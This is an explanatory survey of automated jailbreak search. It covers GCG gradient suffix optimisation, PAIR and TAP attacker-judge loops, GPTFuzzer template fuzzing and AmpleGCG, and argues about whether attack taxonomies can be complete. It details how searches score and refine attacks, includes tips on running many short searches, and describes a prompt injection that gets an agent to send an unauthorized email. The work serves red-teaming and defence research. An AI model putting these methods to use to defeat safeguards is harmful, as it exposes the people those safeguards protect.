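# Automated Jailbreaks and the Limits of Attack Taxonomies

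## Jailbreaks, attack families and the argument against finite lists

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do something its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, and programs now find them too. Some programs use the target model's gradients to guide a search. Others have one language model (the attacker model) write and revise attacks on another. Fuzzers mutate prompts that already work and keep the mutants that succeed. Security researchers sort jailbreaks into named groups such as role-play or encoding, and benchmark builders and developers use those groups to decide what to test and what to repair. Several security specialists doubt that this testing and repair can ever be finished.

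### Basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long on average. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. After training on large collections of text, a model will continue almost anything, including harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until a refusal becomes the likely reply to a harmful request. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency stored in the same weights as the model's other skills, and no separate code enforces it. Many services also put filters around the model to inspect requests or replies.

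The effect of jailbreaks on a model's tendency to refuse varies a good deal. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test published by an industry consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then rewritten by eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may be robust, may have failed to interpret the rewritten text, or may have refused only because it looked like a jailbreak. The benchmark also separates hazards from attacks. A hazard is the kind of harm at stake, such as violent crime, while an attack is the method of getting the model to assist with it, so one attack can be used with many different requests.

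Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) define white-box access in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) as having the model's weights and being able to compute its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while users of most commercial models have black-box access.

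An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was found on, so an attacker can search on an open model and then try the result on a closed one. However, Maple and colleagues found that attacks tuned to one model or model family were often less effective on their wider panel of models.

Studies usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge marks as successful. The rate depends heavily on how a study defines success and how many attempts it allows. Some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, while others require the reply to serve the harmful aim. If an attack works on one attempt in ten, a study that counts individual attempts will report 10 percent. A study that allows ten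 independent attempts per request, and counts a request as a success for the attack if any of them works, will report about 65 percent for the same attack on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons between models, or between attack methods, rest on such mismatches.

### Instances, families and causes

There is no single count of jailbreaks, because the word covers at least three things that can be counted separately. A harmless game shows how they differ.

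*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks through Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password from a model. The developers place the password in the model's standing instructions and, on most levels, tell the model to keep it secret. During about five weeks in late 2024, some 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts to a research version of the game. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reserves "jailbreak" for attacks on a model's own safety training and uses "prompt injection" for text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Keeping the password secret is an application's rule, so strictly speaking, a player who wins has not jailbroken the model. But the two categories overlap, and counting attacks works the same way in both.

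Suppose a player asks for the password spelled backwards, and the model complies. That input is one attack instance. A second player asks for it with a dash after every letter, a third makes the same request in French, and a fourth asks for each letter to be replaced by its place in the alphabet. One person could write hundreds more such instances in an afternoon. All of them ask for the secret in a disguised spelling, so they belong to one attack family, a named group of instances with a stated feature in common. This family could reasonably be called "encoding". MLCommons (2026) reports the same pattern from building its benchmark, where each attack mechanism could take many surface forms.

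Suppose another player asks for a short play in which a forgetful wizard reads the password aloud. This request disguises nothing and belongs to a different family, role-play, but both families may work for the same reason. Pfister and colleagues point out that language models have no strict, built-in separation between a developer's commands and a user's text. Both arrive as tokens in one stream, and a user's request can outweigh the developer's rule. If that is why the backwards spelling and the play both succeed, the two families share a cause, meaning the property of a model or its training that makes an attack instance work.

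It is harder to establish why an attack works than which family it belongs to. Anyone can see from the text that a prompt asks for a reversed word, but testing an explanation of why the model complied takes experiments. The same prompt can also get past different obstacles for different reasons. One level of Gandalf adds a filter that blocks replies containing certain strings, and a word spelled backwards gets through because the filter compares characters. A programmer could narrow that gap in the filter without changing the model. Hong and colleagues therefore draw up separate taxonomies for attack techniques and model vulnerabilities.

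The number of attack families depends on how finely a taxonomy divides attacks, so it isn't a fact about models in the way that the number of working prompts in a log is a fact about the log. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack texts, many of which failed when first tried. They sort such texts into six top-level classes, with techniques and sub-techniques beneath them. The MLCommons scheme has four families, eight categories and seventeen lowest-level "leaves".

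Damianakis and Psounis classify an attack by how its text is built, not by what it asks for, how it reaches the model or how it was found. This matters for automated search because a person and a program can arrive at the same wizard play by different methods. A new search method therefore does not by itself create a new attack family.

### What a taxonomy is for

An attack taxonomy is a finite set of attack families with rules for assigning each attack to one. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of why such a taxonomy is needed, in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, the groundwork for the MLCommons benchmark.

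The most basic use of a taxonomy is to describe attacks. Two laboratories that both report on "role-play attacks" may have tested quite different prompts, in which case their results cannot be compared. Maple and colleagues therefore require that every prompt be assigned to exactly one leaf, under rules explicit enough that independent annotators reach the same answer. The field does not yet have a common vocabulary. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found no standard set of categories.

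Taxonomies also help testers measure coverage. Nobody can try every prompt, so testers have to sample, and they need to define what the sample should represent. Without a taxonomy, collections fill up with famous styles, especially role-play, and a model can score well on them while remaining open to less publicised attacks. An apparent gain in robustness may also only reflect a different mix of attacks. Families give testers strata to sample from and auditors something to check. The finished benchmark includes at least one leaf from each of its eight categories, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover all seventeen.

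A developer who blocks one leaked prompt has dealt with one instance of an attack, and a paraphrase may get through the next day. Organisations want to show, as Maple and colleagues put it, that their repairs address "stable classes of attack rather than isolated prompt templates". On this view, developers repair one family of attacks at a time. They collect examples, train the model or a filter against them, test on fresh examples and move on to the next family.

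An incomplete list of attack families hurts some of these uses much more than others. The list still works as a vocabulary if it includes an "other" category. A coverage figure is still useful if the tester says where the gaps are, though this is harder when nobody has found them yet. Repairing a model family by family most needs a complete list, because an attacker needs only one family that the defender never listed.

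### The argument

Security specialists often doubt finite lists, though they seldom criticize attack families as such. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, says that vendors can block particular techniques once someone discovers them, but that an "endless array" of others remains undiscovered. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly.

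*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the most formal version of the argument. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no consistent finite set of axioms of a certain strength can prove every truth of arithmetic. The adapted theorem states that for any prompt checker, there is some truth about the forbidden prompts that the checker cannot verify. Vassilev concludes that every policy will let some harmful prompts through. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, explained the result as meaning that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

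A guardrail is a rule or a filter, however, and a family is a group of attacks. One family can contain infinitely many instances. Vassilev's own proof that the forbidden prompts are infinite in number shows how cheaply this happens: put a harmless sentence in front of the longest forbidden prompt, and the result is a longer one. Nobody would call that a new kind of attack. To get from "there are always more prompts" to "the list of families can never be finished", the argument needs further steps. Set out in full, it has three premises:

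1. Automated search supplies successful attack instances without practical limit.
2. Enough of these instances fall outside any finite list of attack families.
3. No small set of removable defects lies behind them, as one often does behind software exploits.

Therefore a defence that works by listing families and closing them one at a time cannot be completed.

In the first premise, "practical limit" refers to money, time and queries, so the premise does not require literal infinity. In the second, "enough" means enough for an attacker to rely on; a few attacks that no scheme can classify would not matter much to a defender. In the third, a "defect" is a specific flaw in code or design that a change can remove. A property that developers could remove only by wrecking the model, such as its readiness to follow instructions at all, would be a cause but not a defect.

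David C illustrates the comparison behind the third premise with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. The malicious inputs vary endlessly, but programmers do not have to list them, because a parameterised query ensures that the database never treats anything in the field as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection has an equivalent remedy, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no inherent separation between instructions and data.

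### If a premise fails

Each premise could be false while the other two are true, and the consequences differ.

If the first fails, successful attacks would still exist in principle, but searching would turn up few of them, or would take so much effort that few people would bother. Defenders could then deal with each attack as it appears, and it would matter little whether the families formed a neat list. NIST describes Vassilev's practical aim in nearly these terms: making a new exploit cost more to find than attackers can afford.

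The second premise fails if machines generate endless variations on a limited number of families. A taxonomy could then be complete even though no log of prompts ever would be, and testers could make strong claims about coverage. Damianakis and Psounis hope for something like this. They offer their six classes as an approximation of the attack space and treat the coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. Even a complete taxonomy would not be enough for defence, because a developer may understand what "disguised spelling" means and still fail to build a model that resists every disguise.

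The defender's job would change most if the third premise were false. New families might keep appearing, but if a handful of defects produced them all, developers could fix those defects without needing a complete list of families. Roughly this happened with SQL injection. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults and approaches have since made them rare on websites. If jailbreaks worked the same way, researchers would use a taxonomy mainly as evidence for identifying the underlying defects.

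If all three premises hold, they show only that listing and closing attack families has no end. The practice could still be worthwhile, just as influenza vaccination is worthwhile even though the strains keep changing. The argument also doesn't apply to defences that don't depend on recognising the attack. David C recommends ordinary, deterministic software limits on what a system can do once someone has misled the model inside it, and NIST combines constant searching and updating with preparation for quick recovery after an attack succeeds.

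## How gradient search, attacker models and fuzzers produce jailbreaks

An automated jailbreak method is a search. A program tries an input, measures how close it came to getting the refused behaviour, and uses the result to choose the next one. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026), a study of chained prompt transformations, describes the best-known methods as search or optimization over the space of possible prompts.

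Four features describe any jailbreak search: which part of the input it may vary, how it proposes new candidates, how it scores them, and when it stops. A person playing Gandalf, the password game, is running such a search. The player may vary the whole message, thinks up new wordings, judges each one by reading the reply, and stops when the password appears or they give up. Automated methods replace the player's imagination and judgement with procedures a computer can run thousands of times. The choice of procedures determines the resources an attack requires and which attacks the search can find.

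### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known white-box method. GCG adds a string of tokens, the optimized suffix, after the harmful request and changes only those tokens during the search. The optimized tokens can also go before the request, as in a version described in *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) that otherwise runs the same search.

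Scoring is the harder problem. Nearly all early candidates fail, and a refusal looks much the same whether the model was close to complying or nowhere near it. White-box access gets around this, because the attacker can compute how likely the model was to give some other reply. Zou and colleagues therefore choose a target reply in advance and score each suffix by how probable it makes that reply. The score is a loss, which means that lower is better:

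L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix and y is the target reply. The probability p(y | x, s) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given everything before it. A suffix that raises this probability from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers the loss from about 6.9 to about 0.7. The loss therefore measures the search's progress even though the model may still refuse.

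The target reply is a short opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, rather than the harmful answer itself. A complete answer would make a poor target because many answers would serve the attacker, and the model might be more likely to produce any of the others than the one the attacker wrote down. It would also tie the suffix to a single request. An opening is usually enough because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on to answer. Zou and colleagues also considered targeting only the first token of agreement, but a suffix could produce that token by changing the subject to something harmless. Restating the request keeps the model on topic.

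The next step is to propose better suffixes. If the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and the suffix has ten, changing one token gives about 300,000 possible new suffixes, and finding the exact loss of each takes a separate run of the model. GCG uses gradients to avoid most of that work. It represents each token as a list of 30,000 numbers, all zero except for a one in that token's place. The loss changes smoothly with these numbers, so it has a slope for each one, and a single backward pass through the model computes all the slopes. A steep downward slope for some token at some position suggests that putting the token there would lower the loss.

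The gradient only suggests this, because a slope describes the effect of a very small change and swapping a token is a large one. The estimate is often wrong, so GCG uses the slopes only to shortlist promising swaps at every position. It then picks a random sample from the shortlist, runs the model on each candidate to get its exact loss, and makes the one swap with the lowest loss. After that it computes new gradients and repeats for a fixed number of steps.

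Most of these ideas came from an earlier method called AutoPrompt, which picked one position at a time and tested swaps only there. GCG compares swaps across all positions with the same number of tests. This small change greatly raised success rates in an experiment where the attacker had to make a model output an exact harmful string. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model, GCG succeeded on 88 percent of strings and AutoPrompt on 25 percent. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more safety training, the figures were 57 and 3 percent.

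A suffix that works for one request may fail on another, so Zou and colleagues sum the losses and gradients over a set of requests and choose the swap that most reduces the total loss. They start with one request and add another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. The sum can also cover several models if they tokenize text the same way, which makes the suffix more likely to transfer to other models.

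In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that a single suffix optimized on 25 requests worked on 98 percent of unseen requests to Vicuna-7B and 84 percent of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then tried suffixes optimized on open models against commercial ones, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6 percent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4, 66.0 percent on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2. The GPT-3.5 rate may be high partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which might make attacks on one more likely to work on the other. Success on other models rose during the first half of an optimization run and then began to fall, apparently because the suffix overfit the models it was optimized on.

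### PAIR

An attacker with only black-box access has no gradients to follow. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) for this situation. PAIR uses a second language model instead of gradients and may vary the entire prompt, as long as the request stays the same.

The attacker model starts with instructions that state the objective and suggest ways to persuade a model. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge (another model) scores the reply to decide whether it counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker model's conversation. The attacker model then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, without the earlier attempts. The search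 stops at the first success or when it reaches its query limit.

In Gandalf, for instance, an attacker model might ask for a play about a forgetful wizard and get one that ends just before the password. The judge marks the attempt as failed, but the reply shows that the target accepted the fictional framing and stopped only at the last line, so the next draft should change the ending and keep the rest. GCG's score is more precise than PAIR's but doesn't explain why an attempt failed, which PAIR's attacker model can often work out from the target's reply.

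The results therefore depend heavily on the judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88 percent. They chose Llama Guard, an open model that agreed in only 76 percent of cases, because it labeled just 7 percent of failed attacks as successes. But it also missed 47 percent of the real successes, so PAIR's published success rates may be too low.

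Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests, with at most 90 queries for each. It succeeded on 88 percent of requests to Vicuna-13B, 73 percent to Gemini Pro, 51 percent to GPT-3.5 and 48 percent to GPT-4. It mostly failed against models with heavier safety training, succeeding on 4 percent of requests to Llama 2, 3 percent to Claude Instant 1 and none to Claude 2. Successful attacks took an average of 10 to 56 queries, depending on the target, while GCG used about 256,000 per request.

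On Vicuna, PAIR found a jailbreak in 34 seconds for less than three cents, while GCG took nearly two hours on a data-centre GPU. These savings matter at least as much as the success rates, because the first premise of the argument against finite lists depends on how much time and money a search needs to find attacks.

PAIR found most of its jailbreaks in the first or second query of a conversation, and in very long conversations the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Chao and colleagues therefore ran many short conversations in parallel.

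### TAP

Each PAIR conversation follows a single line of revisions, so a bad idea early on can waste everything after it. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, pursues several lines at once and drops the weak ones. It varies the same thing as PAIR, the whole prompt, and an attacker model still does the writing. One round goes as follows:

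1. The attacker model writes several different revisions of each prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model removes any revision that no longer asks for the original thing.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. Otherwise the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round and discards the rest.

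The search also ends after a set number of rounds without success. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, a standard technique that keeps a limited number of the best partial solutions from each round for the next. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per prompt and no pruning.

The check in step 2 addresses the problem that led Zou and colleagues to restate the request in their target reply. An attacker model can easily drift towards a question that the target will answer because it is harmless. Removing such prompts before they reach the target also saves queries.

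Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on 50 requests, and later versions of their paper include models from 2024. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90 percent of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60 percent and 39.6 queries for PAIR. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94 percent with 16.2 queries, compared with 78 percent and 40.3 for PAIR. TAP did worse against Claude 3 Opus, where it succeeded on 60 percent with an average of 116.2 queries, and against Llama-2-7B-Chat, where it succeeded on only 4 percent.

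They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full version succeeded on 84 percent of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, the rate fell to 48 percent, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per request to compensate. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the rate fell to 72 percent and the number of queries more than doubled. The rate probably fell because off-topic prompts took the place of on-topic ones in the next round.

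Success rates from different papers don't combine into one ranking. PAIR's rate against GPT-4 is 48 percent in its own paper and 60 percent in the TAP paper, which used a different version of GPT-4, other requests and another judge. For GCG on individual requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues report 56 percent and Chao and colleagues report 2 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about such mismatches, which here are larger than most of the differences between methods.

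### GPTFuzzer

Fuzzing is a software testing technique that dates back to 1990. A tester feeds a program large numbers of random or partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Most fuzzers work from a pool of starting inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer selects a seed, mutates it, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or executes a part of its code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the mutant to the pool, where it can be selected and mutated again.

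*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied fuzzing to jailbreaks. Its fuzzer varies a template, the text that surrounds a harmful request, and leaves the request unchanged, so one template can be used with any number of requests. The seeds were 77 templates that people had written and shared online.

Ordinary fuzzers mutate files by changing bits and bytes at random, which would soon turn prose into nonsense. Yu and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite jailbreak templates using five mutation operators. One writes a new template in a similar style, another merges two templates, and the others lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. Because the language model's output is partly random, the same operator can produce different mutants from the same seed.

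Selecting the seed is a real difficulty, since the fuzzer has to choose between templates that have done well and templates it has barely tried. A common rule gives each seed this score and picks the highest:

score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has selected it, N is the total number of rounds and c is a constant. The first term favours seeds with high average rewards, and the second favours seeds the fuzzer has rarely selected. After 100 rounds, with c equal to 1, the second term is about 0.4 for a seed selected 50 times and 2.1 for a seed selected once.

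Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still spend too much effort on the descendants of one early success. Their version arranges seeds and mutants in a family tree, sometimes selects an older template instead of its latest descendant, and gives less reward for successes deep in a single lineage. They compared the rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat by the success rate of the best template each one found. Random selection reached 37 percent, the standard rule 55 percent, and the family-tree version 60 percent. Restricting the fuzzer to a single mutation operator lowered the rate to between 23 and 47 percent, depending on the operator.

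The judge is a small language model that Yu and colleagues trained on replies they had labelled by hand. On questions not used in training, its labels matched theirs about 96 percent of the time. The fuzzer adds successful templates to the pool and discards the others. The search ends when the query budget runs out, or at the first success if the attacker wants an answer to only one question.

The 77 human templates together got Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer 54 of 100 harmful questions. For the other 46, Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer with the five best human templates as seeds, and it succeeded on all of them, averaging about 22 queries. Templates that had failed on every question were also useful as seeds. Starting from them, the fuzzer succeeded on 21 of the 46, though the average rose to about 359 queries.

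In a longer run of 50,000 queries, the fuzzer searched for templates that worked on all 100 questions. Its best template succeeded on 60 percent of the questions, compared with 20 percent for the best human template. In a transfer test with 100 new questions, its five best templates succeeded on more than 90 percent of questions with Claude 2 and more than 60 percent with GPT-4, counting a question as a success if at least one of the five worked.

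A software fuzzer keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing crashes, which helps it explore. GPTFuzzer can't do the same because a language model has no comparable record of what has already been reached. GPTFuzzer's selection rule spreads effort across its pool of templates, but success is the only requirement for adding a new template, even one that closely resembles its parent.

### How later models fare

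Most of the models in these papers are now old, and newer ones resist the same searches much better. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three more recent open-weight models. It succeeded on 62.6 percent of harmful requests to a Qwen model with half a billion weights, 39.9 percent for a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as judged by GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to larger models being harder to optimize against, but the three models also come from different developers, who trained them differently. The search was also shorter than the one Zou and colleagues ran.

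Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, provide a fairer comparison between methods because they used the same 100 requests and the same judge throughout. They also added a baseline that the original papers mostly left out, sending the plain request repeatedly with the same number of queries as the attacks. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one query succeeded. GCG and its baseline had 15 queries per request, while TAP, GPTFuzzer and their baseline had 80.

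| Target model | GCG suffixes | Plain request, 15 queries | TAP | GPTFuzzer | Plain request, 80 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100 | 83 | 75 | 73 | 98 |
| Llama 2 | 42 | 7 | 34 | 39 | 9 |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 22 | 33 | 79 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99 | 56 | 78 | 69 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 7 | 36 | 34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 1 | 9 |

On Vicuna, repeating the plain request 80 times worked better than either TAP or GPTFuzzer. Because a model's replies vary at random, a weakly trained model will eventually comply with almost anything, so some of the success that early papers reported on Vicuna did not require a search method. But on Claude Sonnet 4, GCG suffixes and GPTFuzzer's templates did worse than the plain request. Luo and Han saw the same with well-known persona templates and think that newer safety training probably targets them. Only TAP, which writes its prompts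 in response to the target's replies, did better than the plain request. In pilot runs on the most advanced proprietary models, attacks almost never succeeded, so Luo and Han left those models out of the main comparison.

A jailbreak rate too low to measure on 100 requests can still produce many jailbreaks on thousands. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran TAP on 7,826 harmful requests to each of three Anthropic models, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Without a human expert, TAP jailbroke Claude Opus 4.8 on 667 requests (8.5 percent), Fable 5 on 393 (5.0 percent) and Fable 5.1 on 685 (8.8 percent). The tests on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacker model, which may explain part of the difference between the two Fable versions.

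About half of TAP's successes against each Fable model came in the first round, and PAIR's successes in 2023 also came early. An attacker who wants more jailbreaks from these models would do better to start many short searches than to extend one.

Resistance to PAIR varies widely between models from different developers. *aiXamine* (2026) rates it on a scale where higher is better, and gives 96 to Claude 4.5, 75 to GPT-5, 38 to Grok 4.1 and 20 to Gemini 3. All four score above 94 on two sets of tests without PAIR's cycle of revision, so a developer who ran only those tests would conclude that the models were about equally safe.

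A reusable attack is harder to find than a single success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. TAP still succeeded hundreds of times against Fable 5 because it writes a separate prompt for each request. Automated search thus produced many attacks on the best-defended models tested, but each attack required its own search, and most searches failed. These results support a weaker form of the first premise of the argument for endless attacks than the 2023 figures would have.

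### What the searches produce

The three kinds of search produce quite different texts. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG and TAP to prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read while doing another task for its user. In the paper's side-by-side examples, both methods got the same small model to send an unauthorized email. GCG's text surrounds the attacker's instruction with incoherent fragments of words, names and punctuation. TAP's text is a fluent notice that claims to come from someone in authority, and a person could easily have written it.

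Filters for improbable strings can catch unreadable text, which also tends to transfer less well between models. Chao and colleagues found that 27 percent of the prompts PAIR had generated for Vicuna also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4 percent of GCG's suffixes, although GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5. They suggest that fluent prompts work through their meaning and so exploit weaknesses that similarly trained models share. Fluent attacks can still fail, however. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and even TAP aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded in only about 5 percent of attempts.

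Zou and colleagues found fragments of readable English in some of their optimized suffixes. One was roughly an instruction to agree and restate the request, which was the behavior the loss rewarded. The search was numerical and used no knowledge of English, but it produced something like an instruction a person might type.

GPTFuzzer's output is also readable, but its templates are recognizably altered versions of ones people wrote. Some tell a new story in a familiar style, and others join parts of two older templates.

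### What people still supply

All of these methods generate the final attack automatically, but a person has to set up the search, and that set-up makes some attacks more likely to be found and rules out others.

In GCG, the most important human choice is the target reply. The search looks for suffixes that make the model open with agreement. It would discard a suffix that made the model give the harmful answer straight away, because the target reply would still be improbable and the loss high. GCG can also find suffixes that stop the model from refusing without getting anything harmful out of it. When Tan and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, GCG's success rate on the small Qwen model was 93.3 percent, compared with 62.6 percent when GPT-4o judged the content, because many suffixes had only prevented a refusal. For agents, Hofer and colleagues found that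 targeting a plain sentence in which the agent confirms what it will do worked better than targeting the exact software command they wanted.

The attacker models in PAIR and TAP could in principle write any text, but in practice they depend heavily on their instructions. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for PAIR, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role-play alone accounted for 82 of the 88 requests on which PAIR succeeded against Vicuna. In one experiment, when they removed the example prompts from the instructions, the success rate fell from 93 to 76 percent, and the attacks seemed to them more direct and less creative. Hofer and colleagues likewise gave their attacker model a catalogue of known strategies to work from. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the role-play in PAIR's successful attacks reflects the target's weaknesses and how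 much reflects the instructions.

Success also depends on the attacker model. Chao and colleagues succeeded against Vicuna 88 percent of the time using Mixtral, an open model, and 69 percent using GPT-3.5. They attribute the gap partly to GPT-3.5's own safety training. Hofer and colleagues found that more capable attacker models write better injections, but that some safety-trained models refuse to write them.

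Every black-box search also depends on the judge that scores its attempts, and a search that tries thousands of prompts will find the judge's mistakes along with the target's. In the PAIR runs against Claude Opus 4.8, Franco's panel of five judges confirmed only 15.5 percent of the attempts that the search's own scorer had marked as successes. Most of the rest were the scorer's mistakes. Successes that the scorer wrongly rejected are harder to notice, because the panel never saw the rejected attempts.

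GPTFuzzer depends on its seeds. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their templates show limited innovation and often share expressions and structures, which makes new patterns of attack difficult to find. The five mutation operators are also fixed in advance. Repeated mutation can take a template far from its seed, but each step stays fairly close to the one before, and every intermediate template must succeed on something to be kept. The fuzzer would therefore be unlikely to reach a new kind of attack if getting there from any known one took several failed steps.

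Human knowledge still makes a large difference to the results. On the two models for which *AI Security Leaderboard* reports universal jailbreaks, search with expert guidance found roughly ten times as many as random search. Agents are now also taking over some of the designer's work by writing new search algorithms, as in *Claudini* (2026).

Each search method misses some jailbreaks that others find, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model is safe. Luo and Han report that GPTFuzzer succeeded on 79 percent of requests against Llama 3, while TAP succeeded on 33 percent. Against Claude Sonnet 4, TAP succeeded on 17 percent and GPTFuzzer on 1 percent. A tester who had only one of the two programs would have badly underestimated how vulnerable one of the models was.

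## What it means for the attack space to be unbounded

Someone who says that there is no end to jailbreaks could mean any of four things:

- An attacker can choose from infinitely many strings.
- The strings are finite in number, but nobody could ever try them all.
- However many successful attacks a defender has seen, search will find more.
- However many attack families a defender has listed, search will find more.

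The argument against finite lists depends on the claims about successful attacks and about families. Arithmetic can settle both claims about strings, but they do little to support the argument.

### Counting the strings

A real model reads a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), and each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Vassilev's proof that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore fails for real models, because nobody can lengthen a prompt that already fills the window. Theorists often assume unlimited prompt length for convenience. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) make this assumption in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, and note that they could assume a finite window instead.

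The finite number is still enormous. The optimized suffixes that Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, studied have 20 tokens, and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000. Any token can go in any position, so the number of possible suffixes is

32,000^20 ≈ 1.3 × 10^90

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A computer testing a billion suffixes every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26 suffixes by now.

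But this number depends only on the vocabulary and the length. It would be the same for a model that complied with every request and for one that refused them all, so finding out how many suffixes succeed takes experiments.

### Counting the successes

GCG, the gradient search, normally keeps only the lowest-loss suffix for each request. Liao and Sun also tested the candidates it discards. On 30 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded 20 percent of the time, while trying every candidate raised the rate to 77 percent. Loss predicted success poorly because it is summed over the whole target reply. A suffix could make most of that reply probable but leave its first word improbable, and the model would then start with a refusal and keep refusing.

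For each request it broke, the search found on average about 12,300 different successful suffixes on Llama 2 and 46,200 on Vicuna. The two models share a vocabulary, so they accept the same 10^90 suffixes. The search also ran longer on Llama 2, so Llama 2's lower count probably reflects its heavier safety training.

These successes were very unevenly spread. Liao and Sun ran a second test on 100 requests, including 56 they had picked because the search had already failed on them. With 192,000 candidates per request, the search found about 12,000 successes for each of 16 requests and none for the other 84.

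Liao and Sun then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, to write suffixes directly. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a follow-up, the training data included 200 successful suffixes for each request. AmpleGCG takes about four seconds to write 200 suffixes for a new request. With 200 suffixes per request, it jailbroke Llama 2 on 99 of the 100 test requests, and on average 11 of the 200 worked. With 1,000 suffixes, it succeeded on all 100 requests, and about 38 worked. Increasing the number of suffixes twentyfold, from 50 to 1,000, produced about eight times as many successes, so returns diminished but additional suffixes still added successes.

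The 100 requests that AmpleGCG broke included the 56 for which GCG had found no working suffix, so even 192,000 failures in a row did not prove that none existed. None of AmpleGCG's suffixes had appeared among GCG's candidates.

This is strong evidence of an endless supply of attacks, but only for two small models from 2023. A version of AmpleGCG trained on attacks against four open models succeeded on at most 12 percent of requests to GPT-4, even when it tried 400 suffixes per request.

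### A proof that successful prompts exist

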